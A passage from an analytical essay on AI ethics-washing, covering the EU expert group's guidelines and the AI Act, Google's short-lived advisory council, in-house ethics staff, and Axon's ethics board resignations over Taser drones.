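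2. Technical robustness and safety: the system is accurate, reliable and secure, with a fallback plan if something goes wrong.
3. Privacy and data governance: the developer protects personal data and controls its quality and who has access to it.
4. Transparency: the developer can trace and explain decisions, and people know when they are dealing with AI.
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to everyone.
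6. Societal and environmental well-being: the system benefits society, including future generations, and is sustainable.
7. Accountability: someone is responsible for the results, auditors can examine the system, and people it harms can obtain redress.

The requirements in the guidelines are more specific than the four principles, but they still contain no thresholds. For example, "reliable" does not specify how often a system may fail. The final chapter turned each requirement into questions developers could ask themselves.

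Critics objected early on to the group's membership. Metzinger (2019), in *AI at the service of society*, slides for a European Parliament event, counted 52 experts, of whom 23 came from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. Only four were philosophers. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, included lobby associations in their count and found 26 industry representatives, half the group. They point out that the software company SAP had three links to the group: its own AI expert, the trade association DigitalEurope, and the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) counted 26 business representatives among 56 members, and only six civil society organisations. It also found internal documents in which the Commission had planned for more civil society experts and fewer corporate ones.

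EUobserver found that at least nine of the group's academic and civil society members belonged to institutions with funding ties to large technology companies. One was Floridi, whose Oxford laboratory received money from Google and Microsoft. He said funders had no influence on his research or advice. The Commission refused to release the experts' declarations of independence, saying they contained personal data.

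Smuha, a lawyer who coordinated the expert group at the Commission, defends its mix of members in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The Commission wanted something more practical than another list of principles, so it needed engineers and companies as well as ethicists, and the guidelines would depend on companies applying them voluntarily. These are good reasons to include industry, but they don't explain why it needed about half the seats.

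### What happened to the red lines

The most serious complaint is about what the group removed. Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of defining "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automated identification of people by face recognition, and AI systems that conceal what they are. Industry members then pushed to delete the term "red lines" from the whole document.

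Metzinger told EUobserver that the chair had instructed him to remove every reference to "non-negotiable" uses, and that industry representatives had threatened to leave if the word stayed. Neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final guidelines.

Other evidence supports much of this account. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC in the group, said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DigitalEurope, had made sure the term "red lines" was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. The law firm Freshfields' *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines* reports that an earlier leaked draft had listed "Red Lines for the application of AI", which "should not happen on EU-territory". The draft published in December 2018 had a section on "critical concerns" instead. The documents confirm that the text became softer, but the evidence about who softened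 it comes only from members' testimony.

The change went beyond the heading. One passage of AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines* still said that governments should "never" subject citizens to systematic scoring, but the section on critical concerns objected to large-scale scoring mainly when it was disproportionate, lacked a legitimate purpose or conflicted with fundamental rights. The final guidelines accept scoring that is clearly justified, proportionate and fair. An outsider could prove a breach of "never" just by showing that a government scored its citizens. Under the final wording, the outsider would also have to show that the government's justification was inadequate, which the government could dispute indefinitely.

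Smuha replies that the group adopted the guidelines by consensus, so no faction could impose its views. Any member could have refused to sign and written a dissenting opinion, but none did. The guidelines describe some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute, and advise developers not to proceed with a system in its current form if they can't find an ethically acceptable trade-off. Metzinger's complaint that nothing non-negotiable remained is therefore too sweeping. But developers have to work out for themselves which systems these passages rule out, whereas the proposed red lines named the systems.

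The point about consensus is weaker. A consensus rule keeps any faction from being outvoted, but it also lets a faction block a sentence by threatening to leave. Industry was not alone in using this threat. Floridi and the ethicist Virginia Dignum threatened to withdraw over a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems that become conscious or escape human control. Only a footnote on the subject survived. Smuha reports that disagreements about those risks often cut across the stakeholder groups. Industry members also lost some arguments. According to EUobserver, when Google's representative proposed copying part of the company's guidelines into the text, other members refused.

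In an April 2019 article, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best text in the world on the subject. Häggström had helped him draft passages that the group did not adopt, and shared his disappointment in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019). But in DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), Bonefeld-Dahl praised the outcome as a "breakthrough" by a very diverse group.

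Metzinger's definition of ethics-washing is also narrower than the one used here. His slides define it as organising ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. Many people made this charge during the consultation, and Smuha describes how the group tried to answer it. A small legal task force went through the draft, separated legal duties from ethical ones, and added a statement that the guidelines were not meant to replace or deter regulation. Smuha adds that the Commission had explicitly asked for non-binding guidelines, so critics who wanted binding rules were blaming the wrong body. This is fair to the experts, but it leaves open whether the Commission should have started with guidelines. The disclaimer doesn't settle that either, because guidelines may reduce the pressure for a law even if they aren't meant to.

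### Why policymakers could use the text

Most ethics principles have had little influence on government policy. Stix (2021), in *Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, treats the EU guidelines as an exception and identifies three features that distinguished the way the group produced them.

The group that wrote the guidelines included lawyers, machine-learning researchers and trade unionists, and it could consult the European AI Alliance, an online forum with more than 4,000 members. Stix accepts that industry may have been over-represented, and suggests that the Commission could choose some civil society members directly when an open call doesn't produce enough of them.

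The AI HLEG also asked for feedback twice, whereas most groups that write principles consult people only beforehand, if at all. It consulted the public on a full draft and, after publishing the final text, tested its assessment questions through 50 day-long interviews with companies, two surveys and the online forum.

The guidelines came with "toolboxes" of methods for meeting the requirements. Some were technical, such as testing systems and researching ways to explain their decisions. Others were for organisations and governments, including certification, standards and regulation. These methods gave a civil servant who wanted to act on "transparency" some idea of where to start.

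Stix reports that the guidelines influenced the agenda of Ursula von der Leyen, who became Commission president in December 2019, and that the Commission used the seven requirements in its 2020 plans for legal duties on high-risk AI. This is good evidence that policymakers used the text, but weaker evidence that they used it because of the three features, since Stix studies one case in depth and does not compare it with similar documents that failed. A simpler explanation is that the Commission had asked for the guidelines and already had them when it began to draft a law. Stix also discloses having coordinated the expert group while writing the paper, so two of the most detailed favourable accounts come from the group's coordinators.

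Companies could also accept the toolboxes and requirements more easily than the red lines, because a company can meet a requirement for human oversight and still run its system, while under a red line it could not run the system at all. The group's method may therefore have worked well for setting duties for permitted systems but poorly for deciding what to forbid.

### The assessment list

The group wrote a list of questions for checking whether a system met the seven requirements. It had hoped to test them on real cases before publishing the guidelines, but Smuha explains that a nine-month deadline made this impossible. A trial followed from June to December 2019. More than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020). The group presented a shorter, clearer list in July 2020.

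The list is a questionnaire that organisations can complete online. The tool then charts their score for each requirement and recommends improvements. AI HLEG's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* explains that organisations can choose the questions relevant to their system and add others. Inside Global Tech's *EU High Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* (2020) notes that using the list was voluntary and that no certification scheme existed for companies to show they had followed it.

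*ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies* reports that partners in SHAPES, a European project on technology for older people, found the questionnaire reliable and easy to use. It can prompt teams to discuss problems they would otherwise miss. But its usefulness to a team does not show that its scores are accurate.

Two other applications of the list show the difficulty. In *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0*, a team with business and technical backgrounds assessed an industrial AI system. The system scored lower on human oversight and societal well-being than on the other requirements, but the assessment gave no recommendations for either. *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine* applied the list to a tool for hospitals and warns that developers may struggle to explain in plain language how their own system works. Developers who can't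 explain a system may also be unable to assess it well, even with good intentions.

The larger problem is that both good and bad systems can get a good score. Suppose that 100 of 200 systems are sound. Developers rating their own systems give high scores to 90 of the sound ones and to 80 of the unsound ones, because they are optimistic or have missed the faults. A buyer who picks a system at random has a 50% chance of getting a sound one. Picking from the high scorers raises that chance to only 90 in 170, or about 53%. If an independent assessor gave high scores to the same 90 sound systems but to only 10 unsound ones, the chance would rise to 90%.

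A company's promise to follow the guidelines therefore does badly on the five questions. An outsider could rarely detect a breach, because the requirements contained no thresholds and the company held the answers and the evidence behind them. Nobody outside the company could stop a product, and ignoring the guidelines had no consequences. The company could not change the official text, but it could change which parts of the assessment list it used. These weaknesses do not necessarily amount to ethics-washing, since the Commission openly described the guidelines as voluntary. A company would be ethics-washing if it advertised its own score as proof that a system was trustworthy.

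### Ochigame's argument

Even if the guidelines did little to restrain companies, they may have influenced legislators. The best-known argument of this kind is Rodrigo Ochigame's *The Invention of "Ethical AI"*, published in The Intercept in December 2019. Ochigame, who had spent 14 months as a graduate researcher on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab, argued that technology companies had promoted "ethical AI" as part of a lobbying effort to avoid legally enforceable restrictions on controversial products.

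Ochigame distinguishes three possible outcomes for a technology: voluntary principles with no legal regulation, moderate regulation that requires technical adjustments, and restrictive regulation that limits or bans its use. Companies tend to accept the first two because neither greatly threatens their profits. Large companies may even prefer moderate regulation to none, since they can afford compliance teams more easily than smaller competitors can. Talk of ethics helps them by changing the question from "should police use face recognition?" to "how can we make police face recognition less biased?" In 2019, for example, several American cities banned government use of face recognition, while Microsoft lobbied, notably in Washington state, for milder laws that would require tests for bias.

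Ochigame's most detailed evidence concerns the Partnership on AI, a group founded in 2016 by Microsoft, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind, Facebook, IBM and Amazon. In 2018 it prepared a statement on a Californian law that expanded the use of algorithms to help decide whom to jail before trial. Ochigame and his colleagues thought courts should not use these tools at all, but the draft focused on minimum requirements for using them responsibly. The Media Lab's director, Joichi Ito, wrote privately that the Partnership "water[ed] down" the lab's objections, and discussed with a co-founder of DeepMind how promoting AI ethics had become "whitewashing". The final statement did acknowledge that many experts thought nobody should be detained on a risk score alone, without an individual hearing.

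The emails are valuable because outsiders rarely see how people inside such projects describe them. They show that participants recognised the problem and that the Partnership tried to influence policy, but not that it changed what officials in California did or that any legislature would have acted sooner without "ethical AI". Ochigame's own example also counts against a simple version of the claim, because San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville passed their bans when enthusiasm for corporate principles was at its height.

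The argument contains two separate claims: that ethical commitments delay binding law, and that they make the law milder when it comes. The history of the EU's AI Act is relevant to both.

### From the guidelines to the AI Act

Less than three months after the guidelines, the same expert group published more than 100 policy recommendations. ALLAI's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, written by members of the group, lists a ban on mass-scale scoring of individuals first among the most eye-catching recommendations. The group also asked governments to consider making traceability, auditability and checks before use compulsory for AI that could significantly affect people's lives. So an industry-heavy group that had refused to write "red lines" into a voluntary text recommended a legal ban on one of the practices Metzinger had wanted to rule out.

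Civil society members still thought the recommendations too weak. Pachl called the part on regulation "rather watered-down". Access Now, a digital rights organisation that also had a seat in the group, objected in *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions* that the main aim was to get as much AI into use as quickly as possible, but it welcomed the call to ban mass citizen scoring.

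Von der Leyen had promised to propose legislation on the human and ethical implications of AI within her first 100 days in office. The Commission published a White Paper within that period, in February 2020, setting out options for a law and inviting comments. Two ethicists from the expert group complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

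The guidelines clearly influenced the EU's AI Act. Five of the seven requirements went into the 2021 proposal, according to EUobserver. In a footnote, the Commission called environmental and social well-being "too vague for a legal act and too difficult to operationalise". Under the proposal, developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, would have legal duties on data quality, human oversight, accuracy and security. The final Act's preamble also refers to the 2019 guidelines.

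The Act's bans are less directly connected to the guidelines, because the group had removed its red lines from them. Even so, several practices on Metzinger's list reappeared in some form in the Act.

| Proposed red line | Final guidelines (2019) | AI Act (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen scoring | Acceptable with a clear justification, if proportionate and fair | Bans social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to harmful treatment in an unrelated setting |
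| Automated identification by face recognition | A critical concern | Bans live biometric identification by police in public places, with exceptions such as searching for missing people |
| AI systems that conceal what they are | A critical concern | Requires providers to tell people that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious |
| Autonomous weapons | A critical concern | Not covered, because the Act excludes military systems |

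The Act also prohibits some practices that were not on the list as Metzinger described it, including most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The bans began to apply in February 2025, and a company that breaks them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

This history shows that voluntary guidelines do not always prevent binding law. It is harder to say whether they delayed it. Klöver and Fanta report that the guidelines had one direct effect in November 2018, when the group suspended its discussion of laws because it feared that the guidelines would be late. In their view, the suspension suited DigitalEurope and its members. But the group published its policy recommendations on schedule in June 2019, so the interruption may have harmed the quality of the recommendations more than it delayed them.

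The AI Act did not pass unusually slowly either. It entered into force about 39 months after the Commission proposed it, compared with about 52 months for the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. If the guidelines caused any delay, it was more probably in the two years between their publication and the proposal. Smuha points out that the Commission never declared a pause in new regulation and was reviewing existing laws at the time. Without the guidelines, the Commission might have proposed a law sooner, or it might have spent the same two years working out what the law should require.

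Ochigame's second claim is better supported than his first. Most of the Act regulates how companies build and use high-risk systems, which is close to his category of moderate regulation. The bans are restrictive, but they have exceptions that Metzinger's list lacked. This is consistent with the idea that ethics talk made the law milder, but ordinary lobbying and disagreements between governments could have done the same. Police forces and interior ministries, for instance, had their own reasons to want exceptions for face recognition.

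### The Digital Omnibus

The clearest delay came after the EU had adopted the AI Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital rules. Its changes to the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. For systems used in areas such as hiring and policing, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Makers of products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, got one more year, until 2 August 2028, to meet the duties for AI in those products.

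In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, openly lobbied the Commission to "stop the clock" for two years, complaining of unclear and overlapping rules. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause, but in November the Commission proposed one for the high-risk duties. That month, the *Financial Times* reported that the Commission was under pressure from large technology companies and the American government.

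The Commission's stated reason was that the technical standards were not ready. These voluntary standards, written largely by private standards bodies, explain in detail how to meet the Act's general requirements, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply. Companies could therefore reasonably argue that they would have to meet the requirements before anyone had explained how, although some of these companies had experts on the committees writing the standards.

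The Omnibus shows that companies can delay binding duties, and the timing makes it likely that lobbying contributed. It is poor evidence that ethics guidelines delay law, because the companies publicly argued about cost, complexity and competitiveness and did not ask the EU to rely on their ethical principles instead. The standards are a better example of soft law delaying hard law, since the Act depended on voluntary texts that were late. Although the amendment weakened the Act in some ways, it also added a ban on AI "nudification" apps, which create fake nude images of real people.

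### Evidence from environmental policy

One country's or region's history can't show what would have happened without voluntary rules, but an experiment can come closer. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), by Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz, reports experiments on environmental policy in the United States. The participants were voters, environmental activists and government officials, the people who usually demand laws. The researchers gave some of them information about voluntary programmes in which companies limited their own environmental harm.

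Fairly modest programmes reduced support for stricter government regulation among voters, activists and officials. The result is more striking for activists and officials, who might have been expected to recognise that the programmes were modest. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part, which explains why an industry might prefer a joint code to separate ones. When some companies stay outside, a law is still needed to deal with them.

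The experiment supports part of Ochigame's argument, that voluntary commitments can weaken demand for binding law. It does not show how large the effect is in AI. Participants responded to a description of a programme, without hearing months of argument from campaigners who thought it inadequate. An official's survey answer also may not match how that official would vote on a bill. An environmental programme can include a measurable target for cutting pollution, while most AI principles contain nothing so definite. People might find vague principles less reassuring, or they might assume the principles involve more than they state.

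A model published in 2000 by the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett explains why companies would make such an offer. Its main idea is that people who want a law must first pay to get it. They have to organise, gather evidence and lobby, while companies lobby against them. Events unfold in three stages:

1. Companies decide how far to restrain themselves.
2. Consumers look at what the companies have done and decide whether to pay the cost of organising.
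3. If they organise, both sides lobby and the government sets a binding rule. If they don't, the voluntary measures stand.

Companies can work backwards from the last stage. Let *L* be the value of the expected law to consumers, *V* the value of the voluntary measures, and *C* the cost of the campaign. In a simplified version of the model, a campaign is worthwhile only if

*L* − *V* > *C*

Suppose a law would be worth €100 million to consumers and campaigning for it would cost them €30 million. If companies do nothing, consumers gain €70 million by campaigning, so they campaign. If companies take voluntary measures worth €70 million to consumers, the law would add only another €30 million, which the cost of the campaign would cancel out. Companies therefore have no reason to offer more than €70 million. If campaigning would cost €80 million, they need to offer only €20 million. They will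 take the voluntary measures only if doing so costs them less than complying with the law and fighting the campaign.

Pre-emption need not harm the public in this model. If a campaign costs €30 million, consumers end up with €70 million whether they accept the voluntary measures or win the law, but accepting the measures avoids spending on lobbying. Maxwell and colleagues identify conditions under which self-regulation leaves both consumers and companies better off. They also tested the model on American data about toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation. As the model predicts, companies cut their releases more where these groups had more members, though membership may also reflect other local differences, such as customers who prefer cleaner companies.

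The model fits the EU's experience fairly well. Campaigners had an advantage because the Commission's president had already promised a law, and consumer and digital rights groups had seats on the Commission's expert group. When *C* is low, only substantial voluntary measures can prevent a law, and the guidelines were weak because companies were free to ignore them. Pre-emption seems more likely where campaigners are poorly organised or a legislature rarely passes technology laws. The United States had no comprehensive federal AI law when the EU adopted its Act, but it also had a stronger tradition of not regulating new technologies, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of corporate principles. Some American states have since passed laws on the most advanced AI systems.

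The assumption that consumers know what the voluntary measures are worth is the one that transfers least well to AI. If consumers believe the measures are worth €70 million when they are worth €10 million, they will not campaign, and they will end up €60 million worse off than if they had campaigned and won. Companies then have a reason to invest in the appearance of restraint, which costs less than restraint. A 1986 federal law required American factories to report their toxic releases publicly, so campaigners there could check whether companies had cut them.

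## Google's 2019 advisory council and the power of ethics offices

A company can also suggest restraint by setting up an ethics office, meaning any board, council or team that reviews its ethics. Unlike a list of principles, an ethics office has members who can ask questions, look at unreleased products and object to them. Google closed its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) before the council's first meeting, and it became one of the best-known cases of alleged ethics-washing in AI.

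### Nine days in 2019

Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, announced the council on 26 March 2019. Google had published its AI principles nine months earlier, after staff protested against its work on military drone footage. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Walker (2019) said the council would consider some of the hardest problems arising under the principles, such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning. It would meet four times that year, and Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions.

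The eight members included the privacy economist Alessandro Acquisti, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, the former diplomat William Burns, and Luciano Floridi, who also served on the EU's expert group. Two other appointments were controversial. Dyan Gibbens ran a drone company that worked for the defence industry, and Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

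Acquisti withdrew on 30 March, writing that the council was not "the right forum" for this work. Google employees then published a letter against James's appointment, citing her views on transgender people and immigration and her opposition to action on climate change. By the evening of 1 April, 855 employees and 143 other people had signed it, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019). One drafter argued that AI failures hurt the same groups that the Heritage Foundation's policies already harm.

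Vox's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (2019) recounts that Floridi called James's appointment a "grave error" and recommended her removal, but decided to stay on the council himself. On 4 April, after more than 2,300 employees had signed the petition, Google dissolved the whole council. It said the council could not work as intended "in the current environment" and that it would find other ways to get outside opinions.

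The protest was mainly about who sat on the council. Google might have kept the council if its members had been less divisive, but the council would have had no more power.

### What the council could have stopped

Walker said at the launch that the council would have no set agenda and no power to veto projects, but that its reports would "help keep us honest", according to MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an "AI council" to head off controversy* (2019). Only Google's own staff could refuse a project, and ATEAC had no formal part in their decisions. 9to5Google describes three internal groups: a responsible innovation team that made the first assessment, a group of senior experts, and a council of senior executives for the hardest cases. According to Google's summary of the process, reviewers decide whether to pursue an application of AI, but the executives decide cases that could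 affect several products.

According to Bryson (2019), in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*, Google never intended its advisory council to be an ethics board or to control the company. The council might still have changed Google's mind. Bryson reports that the members were going to spend their entire first meeting, at least a quarter of their total time, on a "stress test" of a draft policy on face recognition. Google had looked for forceful critics who knew things its own staff did not, and Bryson thought they would have tested the policy well.

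This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks Google promised a veto. But Walker also said the council would review projects and help determine whether any broke the AI principles, which sounds like oversight. Its first topic, face recognition, would have been a fairly safe one. Walker told the same audience that Google had already decided not to supply the technology because of the risk of misuse.

Vox called membership an unpaid, "toothless" position and doubted that anyone could understand Google's AI work in four meetings. A dozen experts gave their own diagnoses in MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*. Sam Gregory, of the human rights organisation Witness, said such a group needs the authority to say no to projects. Jake Metcalf, who studies technology ethics, thought companies were comfortable with the daily work of reducing harm, such as running a tool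 that detects bias, but terrified of judging whether to drop a product line.

### A test of organisational power

Many weak ethics offices are harder to judge than ATEAC, because their companies don't announce that the offices lack a veto. In *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025) offer a general test: an ethics office is symbolic if it advertises itself as promoting ethical values but does not promote them. Its members may still be sincere and give thoughtful advice, because the test depends on whether the office has power inside the organisation.

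Biddle and colleagues begin with the political scientist Robert Dahl's idea of power as the ability to get others to do what they would not otherwise do. To explain how a department acquires it, they use a theory that David Hickson and colleagues published in 1971, in which a department has power when other departments depend on it. An office must meet three conditions, each at least to some degree:

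1. It copes with uncertainty. It helps the organisation handle decisions with unpredictable and important results, such as how users or regulators will react to a new system.
2. It is hard to replace. The organisation can't easily get the same expertise from another team or a contractor.
3. It is central. Its work connects with the work of other departments, and the organisation's main business would soon suffer if it stopped.

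Halden, the invented company that sells fraud-scoring software to insurers, has a Responsible AI Council that meets before every launch and never changes a product. If the council disbanded, the next launch would go ahead on schedule. But suppose insurers demand a fairness certificate, and only the council's staff know how to run the tests. Halden would then lose sales whenever the council refused to sign. The council would gain power because customers want something only it can provide, even if Halden's managers are no more ethical than before.

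Biddle and colleagues identify three sources of such pressure: the public and the market, governments, and people the company needs to keep, such as major investors or scarce engineers. They think any of these pressures is hard to keep up for long, especially on a private company.

Outsiders can't observe power directly, so the framework gives journalists, auditors and regulators three groups of questions.

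| Question | Evidence an outsider could look for |
|---|---|
| Is it a genuine ethics office? | A charter; specific requirements it has given to product teams; the values it used to justify them; confidential channels for reporting problems |
| Does it have power? | Projects it has refused or changed; rules that make its approval compulsory; records of whether other teams obey it |
| Does it have the capacity to do its job, and can others monitor it? | Its budget; the number of full-time staff compared with the number of developers; who can dismiss its members; whether employees may criticise the company in public |

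The last group includes offices that have some power but still fail. An office may be too small for the company it monitors, or it may waive its reviews when a deadline is close. In the worst case, unethical managers may take it over and use it to hide misconduct.

An investigator could study documents, interview staff, or put the questions to the company. Biddle and colleagues argue that a company that advertises its ethics has a duty to answer. If it refuses or sends a link to its marketing pages, that is a reason to suspect ethics-washing, although an honest company might also answer badly. This rule is useful because it discourages secrecy. But a company with a skilled communications department could avoid suspicion just by answering well, so investigators should give more weight to records of projects the company refused than to descriptions of its review process.

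### Applying the test to Google's council

ATEAC does poorly on the first group of questions. Google named the values the council would consider but gave it no authority to set requirements for product teams.

The strongest argument that the council would have had power is that it would have been hard to replace. Google chose members for knowledge it lacked, and few companies employ both a former deputy secretary of state and a mathematician from the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences. Even so, Google dissolved the council within days and said it would get outside opinions in some other way. The council would have discussed uncertain questions, but Google's reviewers and executives would have made the decisions, so it would have helped the company cope with uncertainty only when they chose to listen.

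The council clearly fails on centrality, because no project needed its approval. The mandate that Walker announced is better evidence of this than the council's closure, since closing a council that had not yet met could hardly have disrupted anything.

The council also had little capacity, with eight unpaid outsiders and about four days of meetings to cover one of the world's largest AI developers. Google published the members' biographies but did not explain its criteria for choosing them. By this test the council was symbolic, but Biddle and colleagues point out that this does not by itself prove the company was ethics-washing. The contrast between the talk of keeping Google honest and a design that let Google ignore all of the council's advice is stronger evidence for that charge.

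The employees who signed the petition had more of the power Hickson's theory describes, because Google depended on their work and could not easily replace thousands of them at once. They had already helped end the drone contract, and they ended the council in less than ten days.

### Ethics staff inside companies

Companies can easily ignore an outside council, but many also employ people to work on ethics full-time. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology and consulting firms. Four worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics, and their interviews helped show how colleagues saw ethics staff. The researchers also spent about 40 hours in 2022 observing talks, conferences and webinars.

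Most ethics staff found their colleagues friendly and willing in principle, but usually had no authority to require changes, so they relied on persuasion. Ali et al. call them "ethics entrepreneurs" for this reason. One interviewee hardly ever used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams, and instead offered to help them make a better product.

Deadlines were the first obstacle. Product managers controlled each project's time and money, and teams often consulted ethics staff only after training a model. By then, a serious objection meant delaying the launch. Interviewees had better experiences when they joined a project at the design stage and could still influence its direction.

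Companies also judged teams by metrics such as revenue or monthly users, so ethics staff had to show that their proposals would not damage these. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that leaving harmful activity alone would lose the company more money than slowing it down. He never saw evidence that strong. When another interviewee recommended tools for measuring fairness, engineers asked whether they needed to reach 80% or 85%, and often nobody could tell them.

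Companies also reorganised their teams so often that ethics staff lost the contacts they depended on. The same intern had three bosses in three months. Because the work depended so much on individuals, those who objected to a product took a personal risk. One man who had started the AI ethics work at his company left because he feared having to become a whistleblower without any protection.

These accounts fit Meyer and Rowan's idea of decoupling, but ethics staff did change some products, depending on whom they knew and who was willing to listen. A few interviewees described a firmer process, in which every project began with a compulsory impact assessment and a committee had to approve sensitive uses. Such a committee would come much closer to meeting the condition of centrality.

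The study can't show how common any of this was. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. People with complaints may have been more willing to talk, or those in the worst positions may have been too afraid to. Nearly all the evidence comes from ethics staff. As a small check, the researchers asked ten product managers they knew at large companies about responsible AI teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team at their company.

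The interviews predate the rush to release generative AI, and some of what they describe has changed. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025. Early studies described improvised work by individual enthusiasts. Those from 2023 onwards more often found specialised jobs, regular fairness tests and standard documentation, which for some employees had become part of their performance targets. This addresses one of the obstacles Ali and colleagues found.

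However, companies in finance, recruitment and healthcare often listed fairness testing as a formal requirement but rarely provided systematic support or staff with the right expertise. Some practitioners worried that documentation was becoming a compliance exercise. Most of the 161 studies relied on interviews and only two used controlled experiments, so the review is better evidence of what employees say about their work than of whether products became safer. Five of its nine authors work at Microsoft, which has its own responsible AI programme.

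*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) examines a technology organisation that wanted all its teams to adopt responsible AI practices. The researchers had planned to improve its templates, checklists and audits. After sitting in on meetings and interviewing staff, they concluded that the more urgent problem was that many practitioners felt the process had little to do with them and resisted it. One organisation can't represent the industry, but the finding suggests that professional ethics staff and better forms are not enough to make an ethics office central to an organisation's work.

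### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

The best-known conflict over in-house ethics work also took place at Google. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led its Ethical AI research team. In 2020 they and several colleagues wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, including energy use and the biases the models absorb from training text. Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She asked who had reviewed it and why they objected, and set conditions for staying at the company.

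Gebru says Google fired her that December, after she sent colleagues an email questioning the company's commitment to diversity. Google says it accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, told staff that the paper had arrived for review a day before its deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks, and that it left out recent work on reducing the problems it described. Colleagues answered that Google did not normally enforce the two-week rule. Within days, more than 1,400 people, nearly 600 of them Google employees, had signed a letter supporting her, as Kahn (2020) reported in *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher*.

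Google fired Mitchell in February 2021. It said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about race and gender inequality and about Google's treatment of Gebru. According to news reports, she had used a script to search her messages for evidence of discrimination.

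The two sides disagree about whether Gebru resigned and whether the stated reasons were the real ones. Neither disputes that Google's managers could hold back the team's paper, while the team had no comparable power over the company's language models. The team lacked power even if Google was right about the paper and about Mitchell's conduct. The dispute also shows why Biddle and colleagues ask who can dismiss the members of an ethics office. Many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed mentioned Gebru as evidence of the risk they ran, so the case may have discouraged ethics staff well beyond Google.

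Google failed to suppress the criticism. The paper came out in March 2021 and probably became far better known than it would have been without the dispute.

### Axon's ethics board and the power of publicity

Publicity is the main reason to think that an ethics office can work without a veto, and the strongest example is the AI ethics board at Axon, the American company that makes Taser stun weapons and police body cameras. The board's twelve members included academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. It was only advisory, but according to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), it influenced Axon's decisions to keep face recognition out of its products and to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media.

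The board spent more than a year on a proposal for drones armed with Tasers. In spring 2022 it voted 8–4 against even a small trial, in which police would have used the drone only where they might otherwise have fired a gun. On 2 June, shortly after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much larger plan to place armed drones in schools and other public places, linked to live surveillance cameras. The board had never considered this use, though Axon's operating principles required the company to consult it first.

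Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, argued that the only existing response to a mass shooter was "another person with a gun", as Fortune (2022) reported. He denied that Axon was exploiting the killings and said it was right to share the idea as part of a public debate on school safety, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. Nine board members announced their resignation on 6 June. Axon paused the project at about the same time, saying it had only wanted to start a conversation, as Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) reports.

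The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, thanked both the board and the members of the public who had protested online. EFF (2022) disclosed that one of its staff had sat on the board. The protests and the resignations came within days of each other, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Unlike outsiders, however, the board could reveal that experts who had studied the idea for a year had rejected a far more cautious version of it.

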